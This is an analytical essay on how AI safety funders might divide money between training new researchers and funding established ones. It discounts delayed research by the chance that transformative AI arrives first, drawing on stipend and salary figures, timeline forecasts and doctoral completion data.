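# Training New Researchers or Funding Established Ones When the Arrival of Transformative AI Is Uncertain

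## The choice facing research funders

Governments, charities and companies that fund research divide their money between training new researchers and supporting established ones. Most disciplines have no single deadline for results, and funders divide the money to keep the field staffed. Some funders, however, want researchers to finish as much work as possible, above all on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. Forecasters define this threshold differently and disagree about when AI will reach it, so these funders do not know how long they have.

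Supporting a doctoral student is not obviously cheaper than hiring a researcher. Suppose a charity has $600,000 to spend. *Funding Your Graduate PhD Degree* (2024), a guide from the electrical engineering and computer science department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists pay of $4,547 a month for a doctoral research assistant in 2024–25, plus $61,990 for tuition and $3,603 for health insurance. The total is about $120,000 a year, some 4% more than in the department's 2023 guide, and at that price the charity could support one student for five years. The same money would cover a salary for three to five years at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety institute whose *Research Scientist* advertisement offers $120,000 to $190,000 a year. It would last 16 to 29 months at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, where the *Research Stream Lead* advertisement offers a base salary of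 $250,000 to $450,000. An employer also has costs on top of salary, such as benefits and computing.

The payoff delay, the time between spending money on someone and the first useful research that results, is usually longer for a student than for an established researcher. It may be very short for a scientist who already works in the field and can run to years for a student, though many students publish before they graduate. How much the delay matters depends on the funder's timeline distribution, the probabilities it assigns to each possible arrival date of transformative AI. If a funder puts a 40% chance on arrival within five years, it faces the same chance that a student starting a five-year doctorate now will still be enrolled when transformative AI arrives. If it puts the chance at 5%, it can almost ignore the problem.

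An established researcher is someone who can already set a research direction and work without supervision. Newcomers reach that point through a training pipeline of courses, fellowships, doctorates and other steps. Credentials are only a rough guide to who has reached it. FAR.AI, for example, will consider scientists with either a doctorate or several years of research experience.

### What the money can buy

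Public agencies fund many doctorates but seldom cover the full cost. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, offers $159,000 per student in its graduate fellowship competition for the 2027 fiscal year. This covers three years, with $37,000 a year for the student's stipend and $16,000 a year for the university in place of tuition. The university must absorb any tuition above that, which at MIT's 2024–25 rate would be about $46,000 a year. NSF expects to make 1,500 awards, down from 2,500 in the previous round, which drew nearly 14,000 applicants. In Britain, the public funder UK Research and Innovation sets minimum funding for 2026–27 at a stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238, according to its *Guidance for training grant holders*.

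Charities have paid for doctorates specifically in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 annual stipend in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The institute took no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme. Professors also commonly pay doctoral students as research assistants out of project money, so a grant to an established professor can fund a doctorate too. According to MIT's *Graduate Tuition & Aid*, 40% of doctoral students in the university's college of computing held research assistantships in 2024–25, 40% held fellowships and 18% taught.

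In AI safety, "fellowship" usually means a mentored research programme of a few months for people entering the field. MATS, a non-profit with 631 alumni, will run its next one for twelve weeks from January 2027, in Berkeley and London. Each fellow receives a stipend of $6,400 a month, or about $18,000 in total. Fellows on the technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month of computing, or at most $44,000 in total. These figures exclude housing, meals, travel and the mentors' time. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. The AI company Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week for four months, or roughly $65,000 each. Its competitor OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026 for researchers outside the company, partly to develop new talent (OpenAI, 2026).

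*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and training programmes have published about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows will finish these programmes in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

A funder can also pay people to move in from another field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) does this through its *Career development and transition funding*, for which applicants propose their own budgets. It is open to paying for a software engineer's three months of study in information security, a physicist's six months of retraining, or a year's sabbatical for a professor of machine learning who wants to explore safety research. The professor already knows how to run a research project and needs to learn only the subject, so the payoff delay could be far shorter than a student's. The same programme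 also pays for degrees. One recipient, Alexandra Souly, used a grant for one stage of her training, a master's degree in London. She had been a software engineer at Microsoft and had taken an introductory course on AI safety. After the degree, she interned at a research centre in Berkeley and then joined the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Postdoctoral researchers fall between students and established researchers because they have a doctorate but work under a mentor. The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral award provides $80,000 a year for up to three years, plus $10,000 for research expenses, according to University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

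Salaries and project grants support established researchers. Donors can fund salaries at non-profits by supporting the organisation, while AI companies pay their own safety staff. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertisement lists a salary range of $350,000 to $500,000. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organisations anywhere in the world and covered both research and training programmes. Grant sizes vary with the project, so salaries are a better guide to the cost of funding an established researcher.

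Funders use the term capacity-building for work meant to increase the number or skill of people in a field, as opposed to doing the field's research. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It is one of the funder's three main teams working on AI risk, and its 11 staff make up a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. These figures come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay that one of the team's grantmakers published in early 2026. Only part of this money goes to training researchers. MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, are among the largest grantees, but the team also funds conferences, university groups and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and it works on catastrophic risks other than AI.

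### A career, a grant and a budget

Arguments about training often conflate three decisions made by different people: a student chooses a career, a funder chooses between two grants, and a field, or the handful of large funders who act for it, divides a whole budget. The funder and the field are the ones choosing between trainees and established researchers, and both can use what students do with their careers as evidence.

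The Coefficient Giving essay starts with individual careers and sets out what people in the field call the multiplier argument, which holds that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. This is a sound reason for a person to consider recruiting, provided that the friend really is as able and would not have joined the field anyway. It cannot settle how a funder should divide a budget, because a field in which everyone recruits produces no research. The author also considers talent across the field, and thinks that many of the latest hires at the larger safety organisations would achieve more by founding or joining capacity-building groups, but offers this as intuition and concedes having no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group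 Redwood Research and whom the author interviewed, was more guarded. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of getting more safety research done, and thought it "very unclear" which was better, though MATS looked at least competitive.

The team does have evidence that its programmes change careers. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%. The sample leaned towards the team's own grantees, because some of the organisations that supplied names did capacity-building work. Respondents also knew who was asking. A more basic limit is that the survey measured influence on people, not how much research followed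 or how soon.

A funder choosing between two grants needs to know each one's counterfactual effect, the difference between what would happen with the funding and what would happen without it. This difference can be surprisingly small. MIT's department guarantees full funding to doctoral students who make good progress, so a charity that spends $600,000 on a student the department has already admitted may not add a student. The money may instead relieve the department's budget, or free the student from teaching or from a professor's choice of topic. Under its rules, Coefficient Giving may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere, and it counts teaching duties and restrictions on research focus as reasons to provide funding.

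Recipients' estimates of how much grants and training changed their careers vary widely. Bryce Cai, who moved from a biology software company into evaluating AI models for biological risks, thinks the move would have come several months later without a transition grant. Julian Hazell, now a grantmaker, would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but credits a grant and a fellowship with getting there much faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is certain it would not exist without MATS. The essay's author chose the Hazell and Hobbhahn accounts and admits to some cherry-picking, so they illustrate the range but cannot give an average. A grant that brings someone into the field six months early adds six months of research, and a funder who credits it with the whole career will badly overvalue training.

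Dividing a whole budget raises problems that a single grant does not. Supervisors can usually take one more student, but there may not be enough of them for a thousand more. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a field with strong pipelines for young technical researchers and too few senior people to guide them, so each additional training place would be worth less than the one before. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, with only a tiny number of advisers to vet the opportunities. Recruiters have good reason to stress a shortage of staff. But if anything close to that much money arrives, people worth funding will be scarcer than funds. A reader of the capacity-building essay argued in reply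 that this is a reason to start training them now.

### The quantities that decide it

Each decision depends on how long the research takes to pay off, what it costs, and how good the researchers are. How much the delay matters depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive by different dates. The cost depends on who is paying. For a doctoral student whose total cost is $120,000 a year, NSF pays $53,000. Quality matters because a year of an experienced researcher's time is not equivalent to a year of a beginner's, and because some beginners will eventually surpass the people who taught them.

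The value of training also depends on the share of trainees who stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and shorter or less selective programmes may well retain fewer. Funders also disagree about which jobs count as staying. The Future of Life Institute considers it harmful to work, even on a safety team, at a company that is racing to build general AI and not pushing for strong binding regulation. Its fellows agree to donate half their gross pay if they take such a job within two years of the fellowship.

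A trainee's budget seldom includes the cost of supervision, because the mentor's salary comes from another source, but teaching takes time away from the mentor's own research. The choice also depends on how many useful years the trainee will have. A student who starts in 2027 and finishes in 2032 might have a thirty-year career ahead, but if transformative AI arrives in 2035, only three of those years will come before it.

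## How an uncertain arrival date discounts delayed research

A student who finishes training in 2032 will have no useful years if transformative AI arrives in 2031 and a whole career if it arrives in 2070. A funder who does not know the date has to average over the possible arrival dates. The usual method is to weight each future year by the survival probability S(t), the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived within t years. If S(6) is 0.6, a year of research done six years from now counts for 0.6 of a year done today.

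The expected value V of a researcher's work is the value of each year's research multiplied by S(t) for that year, added up over the years:

V = q(1)S(1) + q(2)S(2) + q(3)S(3) + …

Here q(t) is the value of research from year t if it comes in time. If q is the same every year, V is q times the number of years the researcher can expect to work before transformative AI arrives. For a trainee, V is the same sum without the early terms. The number of missing terms depends on the payoff delay, which should include the time other people need to take up the results.

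### A constant yearly chance

Suppose first that transformative AI, if it has not yet arrived, arrives at a constant rate h per year. The probability that it has not arrived after t years is then S(t) = e^(−ht). At h = 0.1, the chance of arrival is a little under 10% in the coming year and 39% within five years, and the median arrival is 6.9 years away. Ignoring retirement, a researcher who starts today can expect to work for 1/h years before it arrives, or ten years at this rate.

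A trainee who starts d years from now can contribute only if transformative AI has not arrived by then. The chance of that is e^(−hd), and if it hasn't arrived, the trainee has the same prospects as someone starting today. The trainee's expected research time is therefore e^(−hd) times that of someone starting now. With h = 0.1 and a five-year delay, the fraction is 0.61, or about six expected years instead of ten. To break even, the trainee must be e^(hd) times as productive, here 1.65 times. Retirement does not change the ratio as long as both people have careers of the same length.

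| Yearly rate h | Median arrival | Break-even, 1-year delay | Break-even, 2-year delay | Break-even, 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1.65 | 2.72 | 12.2 |

The penalty depends only on the product of h and d, so a five-year doctorate at h = 0.1 carries the same penalty as a one-year conversion course at h = 0.5. The penalty also grows faster than the delay. At h = 0.5, a newcomer who needs one year of training has to be 1.65 times as productive as someone already at work to make up for the delay, which is conceivable, but one who needs five years has to be twelve times as productive.

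### When the rate itself is uncertain

Nobody knows h, so S(t) has to be averaged over the values h might take. If a funder gives even odds to a fast path, with h = 0.5, and a slow path, with h = 0.05, S(t) is the average of the two curves. It falls to one half after 3.6 years, the median arrival time, and to 0.43 after five years, so a five-year training has a 57% chance of ending after AI arrives.

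Training looks more worthwhile when judged by expected years of work than by those two figures alone. A researcher who starts today can expect two years of work on the fast path and 20 on the slow path, for an average of 11. A trainee with a five-year delay can expect about two months on the fast path and 15.6 years on the slow path, for an average of 7.9. The trainee's work is therefore worth about 72% as much as that of an equally able researcher who starts at once, and the break-even ratio is 1.4.

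The slow path dominates the average because most of the research happens there, whoever does it. It supplies ten of the 11 expected years of research from someone who starts today, and nearly all of the trainee's. On the fast path the trainee loses almost all of the research time, but there was so little to lose that the average falls by less than one year. The same point can be seen from what the funder will believe when the trainee is ready to start. If five years have passed without transformative AI, the odds that AI is on the slow path will have risen from even to more than nine to one.

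The common shortcuts that replace the whole distribution with one number all give the trainee too low a value. A funder who plans on the median assumes arrival in 3.6 years and gives the trainee a value of zero. Planning on the mean arrival, 11 years away, gives 55%. Averaging the two rates to 0.275 and treating that as the known rate gives 25%, and a constant rate chosen to match the median gives 38%.

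The timing of an early arrival also matters. Suppose a funder puts a 90% chance on arrival in exactly six months and leaves the other 10% to the slow path. Someone who must first train for five years is then worth 64% as much as someone who starts research today, because neither gets much done if AI arrives in six months. If the 90% moves to exactly five years from now, the trainee is worth only 24% as much. Training compares worst when AI arrives just as the training ends, because the established researcher has had five years to work and the trainee none. Moving a forecast from "around 2031" to "next year" therefore lowers the value of both kinds of funding, but it can raise the value of training relative to research.

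### The assumptions behind the 72%

The calculation treats a year of research as equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives. If research has more influence when AI arrives early, the trainee's fraction falls. The calculation also treats the two people as equally good researchers, so time is the only difference between them. It leaves out other reasons to prefer early work, such as a research discount rate or the chance that AI makes human research redundant before it transforms anything else.

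It also assumes that someone pays both people's salaries for as long as they work. In the two-rate example, a five-year grant to an established researcher buys 3.1 expected years of research, while the trainee's 7.9 expected years all come after the training grant has run out. Comparing these figures directly would credit the training grant with research that depends on others paying decades of salaries.

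The 72% also depends on a long horizon. If both people stop work 30 years from now, giving the trainee a 25-year career, the fraction drops to 64%. If the funder counts only the next ten years, perhaps because it doubts anyone can foresee what happens later, the fraction is 36%. Most of the case for slow training therefore depends on work that people would do in the late 2030s and after.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

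Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, makes the fullest argument that funders should take those years seriously. Ord counts AI as transformative when it would be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and when it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He keeps the definition loose on purpose, because he wants the date by which plans need to have produced results. He concedes that people may have trouble naming the year even afterwards.

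The essay's central claim is that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Ord argues this because well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to give very little chance to the possibility that some of those people see more clearly. This argument depends on the assumption that the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge, so a funder with good grounds for trusting one group over another could resist it.

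Ord's other reason is harder to dismiss because it comes from the forecasters themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 he published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval (which leaves out 10% of the probability at each end) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also reproduces forecasts that Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks a simple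 mixture of the three would be a respectable forecast.

The essay breaks Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution down by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability. Applying the formula to these figures, with straight lines between the points and both people stopping work after 30 years, gives a five-year trainee about 56% of the value of a researcher who starts at once. A constant rate with the same median would give 42%.

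Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to 100. The essay applies it to writing another book, which Ord had come to think there was no longer time for. A book needs about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have (S(5) = 0.8). A trainee does slightly worse than the book, because the established researcher is working during the five years that the trainee misses. Over a 30-year horizon, Ord's figures give the trainee a little over 70% of the established researcher's expected value.

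Ord lists projects that can bring large benefits, but only after some years: earning a doctorate, training promising students in AI safety or governance, founding a research field, starting an organisation or company, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, making a major career change, and rising through a large organisation or government. Most of them do less good than quicker options if only the next three years count. The benefits of some, however, compound. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples were picked in hindsight and began when hardly anyone expected transformative AI within a few years, so they are better evidence of how large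 the benefits of slow projects can be than of how often such projects succeed.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, as training can, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. The figure of half isn't based on data, and the risk of early arrival can't explain so large a discount by itself. With an 80% chance of having five years, the slow option stays ahead if it was at least 1.25 times as good as the quick one. For a ten-year project, the ratio is roughly 1.7. Ord identifies another factor that must account for the rest of the discount. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable, in some cases by more than the arrival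 risk does.

Ord still thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for early arrival, and compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Ord's complaint about neglecting late arrival is directed at professionals already working on AI risk, who may have moved from hedging to betting on an early date. Ord is not sure of this, because nobody can see the whole portfolio of work. The world would also have changed by the time of a late arrival, possibly with different leading companies and core technology, which is a reason for funders of training to favour research skills that will outlast today's models.

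### What current forecasts imply

Several prominent forecasts have moved earlier since Ord wrote in March. But the choice of milestone can matter more than the choice of expert. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put the central estimate in the 2030s. Even with one definition, rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years.

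The shortest detailed forecast comes from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and so be able to automate all white-collar work, range from 35% to 65%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

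Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his view most, as AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. He argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of ability, because companies want whatever improves models and can do without a deep theory of why it works. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years.

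Erdil, who now also works at Google DeepMind, is the most sceptical of the group. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in software, in which AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips, the improved AI finds more ways, and ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in such a loop, and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

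The table shows the share of a delayed researcher's value that remains under each forecast. The calculation assumes a constant arrival rate for transformative AI and treats any date given without a probability as the median.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Kept after 1-year delay | Kept after 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 40–69% | 1–15% |
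| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | 67% | 13% |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2–3 years | 71–79% | 18–31% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | 80% | 33% |
| Ord | AI able to take over, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 | 94% | 75% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 95% | 77% |

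A one-year delay is tolerable on almost any of these views, but a five-year delay loses a quarter of the value on the longest forecasts and nearly all of it on the shortest. The choice of forecaster matters less than this gap suggests, because the last column understates the value of training in the upper rows. It assumes that the risk in the next year or two continues at the same rate indefinitely, which few forecasters believe. Someone who gives even odds to superintelligence before 2028 may well think that, if it has not come by 2030, some obstacle has turned up and the wait could be long. Erdil's figures follow this pattern. A constant rate that matched his 20% chance before 2029 would leave a five-year trainee with 59% of the value, compared with 77% for a rate based on his 2040 median, though the two figures refer to somewhat different events.

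Two more adjustments make early arrival less likely. First, the forecasts of Christiano and the AI Futures Project apply if nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a funder needs a probability that accounts for possible slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause. Second, some of the milestones may fall short of Ord's threshold. Human-level cognition in Hassabis's sense could exist for a while before AI doubles the pace of science, and research done in that interval might still be useful.

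### Whether the progress of 2026 favours the short forecasts

An obvious objection to broad timelines is that people with short ones have lately been right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies expected it to be a little too fast, since what they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in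 September 2026. Todd, whose forecasts were more bullish than most, had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Professional AI forecasters have had similar surprises. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 66 hours). In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making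 progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures group calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4% according to the group's most aggressive model.

This record is good evidence against dismissing early arrival, but weaker evidence about the date. Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work. The question closest to Ord's threshold was whether the economy would look different by now, and most forecasters correctly expected little change. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of transformative AI itself, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Extrapolating a trend to a date also requires a known endpoint. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's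 August forecast, acknowledges that nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Forecasters with short timelines have also made the opposite mistake, expecting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd still rates the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 a few years ago, had moved back to 2030 by early 2026 and has since moved earlier again. The November forecast relies most on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. A model that gives a probability under 4% to something that happens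 within three months is also badly wrong. This time it predicted progress that was too slow, which is a reason to shorten the forecast, but such a large error is also a reason to widen it.

Erdil has seen the same evidence and stays at 20%. A funder with no special insight could reasonably put more weight on early arrival than Ord did in March and still keep a good deal on late arrival. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for concrete signs that long forecasts need revision, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Patel notes that Anthropic's closest measure, the share of its research and development led by its model Claude, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The two measures differ, but at that rate the sign could appear within months.

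In the two-rate example, giving more weight to the fast path raises the productivity a trainee needs to break even. At even odds between the fast and slow paths, a five-year trainee had to be 1.4 times as productive as a researcher who starts today. If the funder gives the fast path 80%, the median arrival is less than two years away and there is a 78% chance that the training ends too late, but the trainee still keeps 58% of the value and breaks even at 1.7. The break-even ratio is 2.2 at 90% and 3.1 at 95%, where few five-year programmes are likely to be worth starting for the average student. Even at 95%, someone who needs only one year to become useful would keep 73% of the value.

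## How soon people in training begin to contribute

Many doctoral students publish years before they graduate, and someone who finishes a twelve-week fellowship still has a lot to learn. It is therefore more accurate to give each training route an output profile, meaning the share of a person's eventual yearly output that they produce in each year after starting. Treating training as a single delay assumes that trainees produce nothing useful until it ends and then immediately work at full strength.

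Suppose, for illustration, that a doctoral student produces nothing useful in the first year, a quarter of a full year's output in the second, half in the third and fourth, three-quarters in the fifth and sixth, and the full amount after graduating. In the survival formula, this student is equivalent to four people who each do a quarter of the work and start after one, two, four and six years. If transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the student is worth 74% as much as an equally able researcher who starts at once. A student who produced nothing for six years would be worth 55%. At a rate of 0.5, these figures fall to 29% and 5%. Early output therefore matters a great deal to a funder who expects AI soon, since at the higher rate more than four-fifths of the student's expected research comes before graduation.

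### How long a doctorate takes

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys everyone who earns a doctorate in the United States. According to its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, people who received computer science doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from first entering graduate school and 8.0 years from their bachelor's degree. Their median age was 30.4. The 5.7-year figure is the right one for a funder who pays from the first day of the programme, since the longer ones include separate master's degrees and time away. According to the Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014), fewer than 10% of those who graduated between 2004 and 2012 had finished within five years of entering graduate school.

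Students also have to wait before the doctorate starts. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), a post for junior AI safety researchers, says that students who apply in December cannot start until about the following September. A student who applies this month would start in September 2027 and, at the median pace, graduate in mid-2033.

These medians leave out everyone who never finishes. Of the engineering and computer science students who began doctorates at the University of California between 2009 and 2014, a quarter had left within four years and only 67% had graduated within eight, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Completion rates were lower in the 1990s. Across all fields, the Council of Graduate Schools (2008) found that 23% of students had finished by their fifth year, 46% by their seventh and 57% by their tenth.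 Computing, with data from only 17 programmes, had the lowest ten-year rate, at 41.5%, and a quarter of its students left within two years. CRA cautions that those years included the dot-com boom, when computing students had unusually good reasons to leave. They may have similar reasons now, as the National Academies cite an average starting salary of $107,500 for new computer science graduates with only a bachelor's degree, nearly double the highest doctoral stipends.

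Completion rates are an imperfect measure of success for a funder who wants research done before a deadline, because a student who leaves after three years to join a safety team counts as a dropout. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, took a similar path. He began safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant, paused his doctorate in machine learning, and joined MATS in early 2023 before starting Apollo.

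Graduates also may not continue their research in public. CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, a survey of university departments, found that 61% of new computing PhDs with known jobs went to industry in 2025. Miserocchi (2026) found that AI researchers publish less after moving to top firms, resulting in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year. Some of these researchers may be making AI safer inside their companies, but a funder that expected open research has lost part of what it paid for.

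### What students produce before they graduate

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that people who worry about timelines make a basic error when they assume a doctorate delays a career by however many years it lasts. He thought a doctorate was closer to an entry-level research job, although classes often take up much of the first year or two in the American system. He pointed to Collin Burns, who was only in the second year of a doctorate when he wrote a paper that Lawsen thought clearly counted as a contribution.

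*On the shoulders of students* (2011) reports that, in a large survey of doctoral students who had completed at least one year, 66% of those in engineering and 52% of those in science and mathematics had already produced some research output. For journal articles alone, the figures were 47% and 44%. In a smaller dataset, slightly more than 80% of students had contributed to at least one publication since starting. Students who published took no longer to finish than the others and were more likely to finish, perhaps because abler students are more likely both to publish and to finish.

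The surveys count students with any output at all, even a single conference paper or fourth authorship of one article. They are also old, and none of them measured whether anyone used the research. They justify a value above zero in the middle years of the profile, but a funder can't use them to work out whether a third-year student does half as much as a graduate or a tenth as much.

### The dispute over doctorates

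Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI and did a doctorate at Berkeley, argues that more people entering AI safety should do one too. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan focus on research leads, who generate ideas, filter them and decide how to respond to the results. They consider the shortage of research leads one of the field's main shortages, and becoming one typically takes about five years.

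The argument depends on how often researchers get feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone learns only twice a year whether their judgement was good. An experienced mentor can often see at once that an idea is a dead end and explain why, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback about 26 times as often. A doctorate also provides three to five years of funding and enough freedom to try two or more ambitious research programmes. Gleave thinks the alternatives usually lack one of these advantages. Independent researchers have freedom but seldom a mentor, while research engineers have managers but mostly carry out other people's ideas. Non-profits often have a fixed agenda and junior staff.

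Gleave does not think a doctorate is the best preparation for most jobs in the field, and says someone who wants to be a strong engineer will learn faster on a good team. Gleave does claim that doctorates have a better record of producing research leads, based on personal impression and the observation that most leads at the big industrial laboratories seem to have a doctorate. That observation is weak evidence for the value of the training, because universities select people who would probably have done well elsewhere.

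*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is a reply from experience, by someone who started a doctorate on AI safety in Germany and quit. Its author argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world, that students are too far from the AI companies to know which problems are urgent, and that they lack the computing power and access to work on the most advanced models. Doctorates also make many people unhappy, which lowers their productivity, and they last three to seven years depending on the country. As for needing the degree, the author says the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. (Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models.)

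The two authors disagree less about learning than their essays' titles suggest. Both think quick feedback is what matters, and both describe a student who sees a supervisor about once a week. Gleave pictures a leading professor who can predict how a project will turn out, while the other author pictures a supervisor with many students and perhaps no expertise in the student's topic. Both situations are common, so a funder would learn more by asking a supervisor's current students than from any general view of doctorates. Gleave agrees that an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

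The student's topic affects the output profile even more. Gleave warns that a doctorate may have nothing to do with safety, and that students will learn to judge whether a project will work but very little about whether the result matters. A student who spends six years on an unrelated topic before moving into safety has contributed nothing to safety in that time, however many papers they published. That student's value falls back to 55% of an established researcher's at an arrival rate of 0.1, and to 5% at 0.5.

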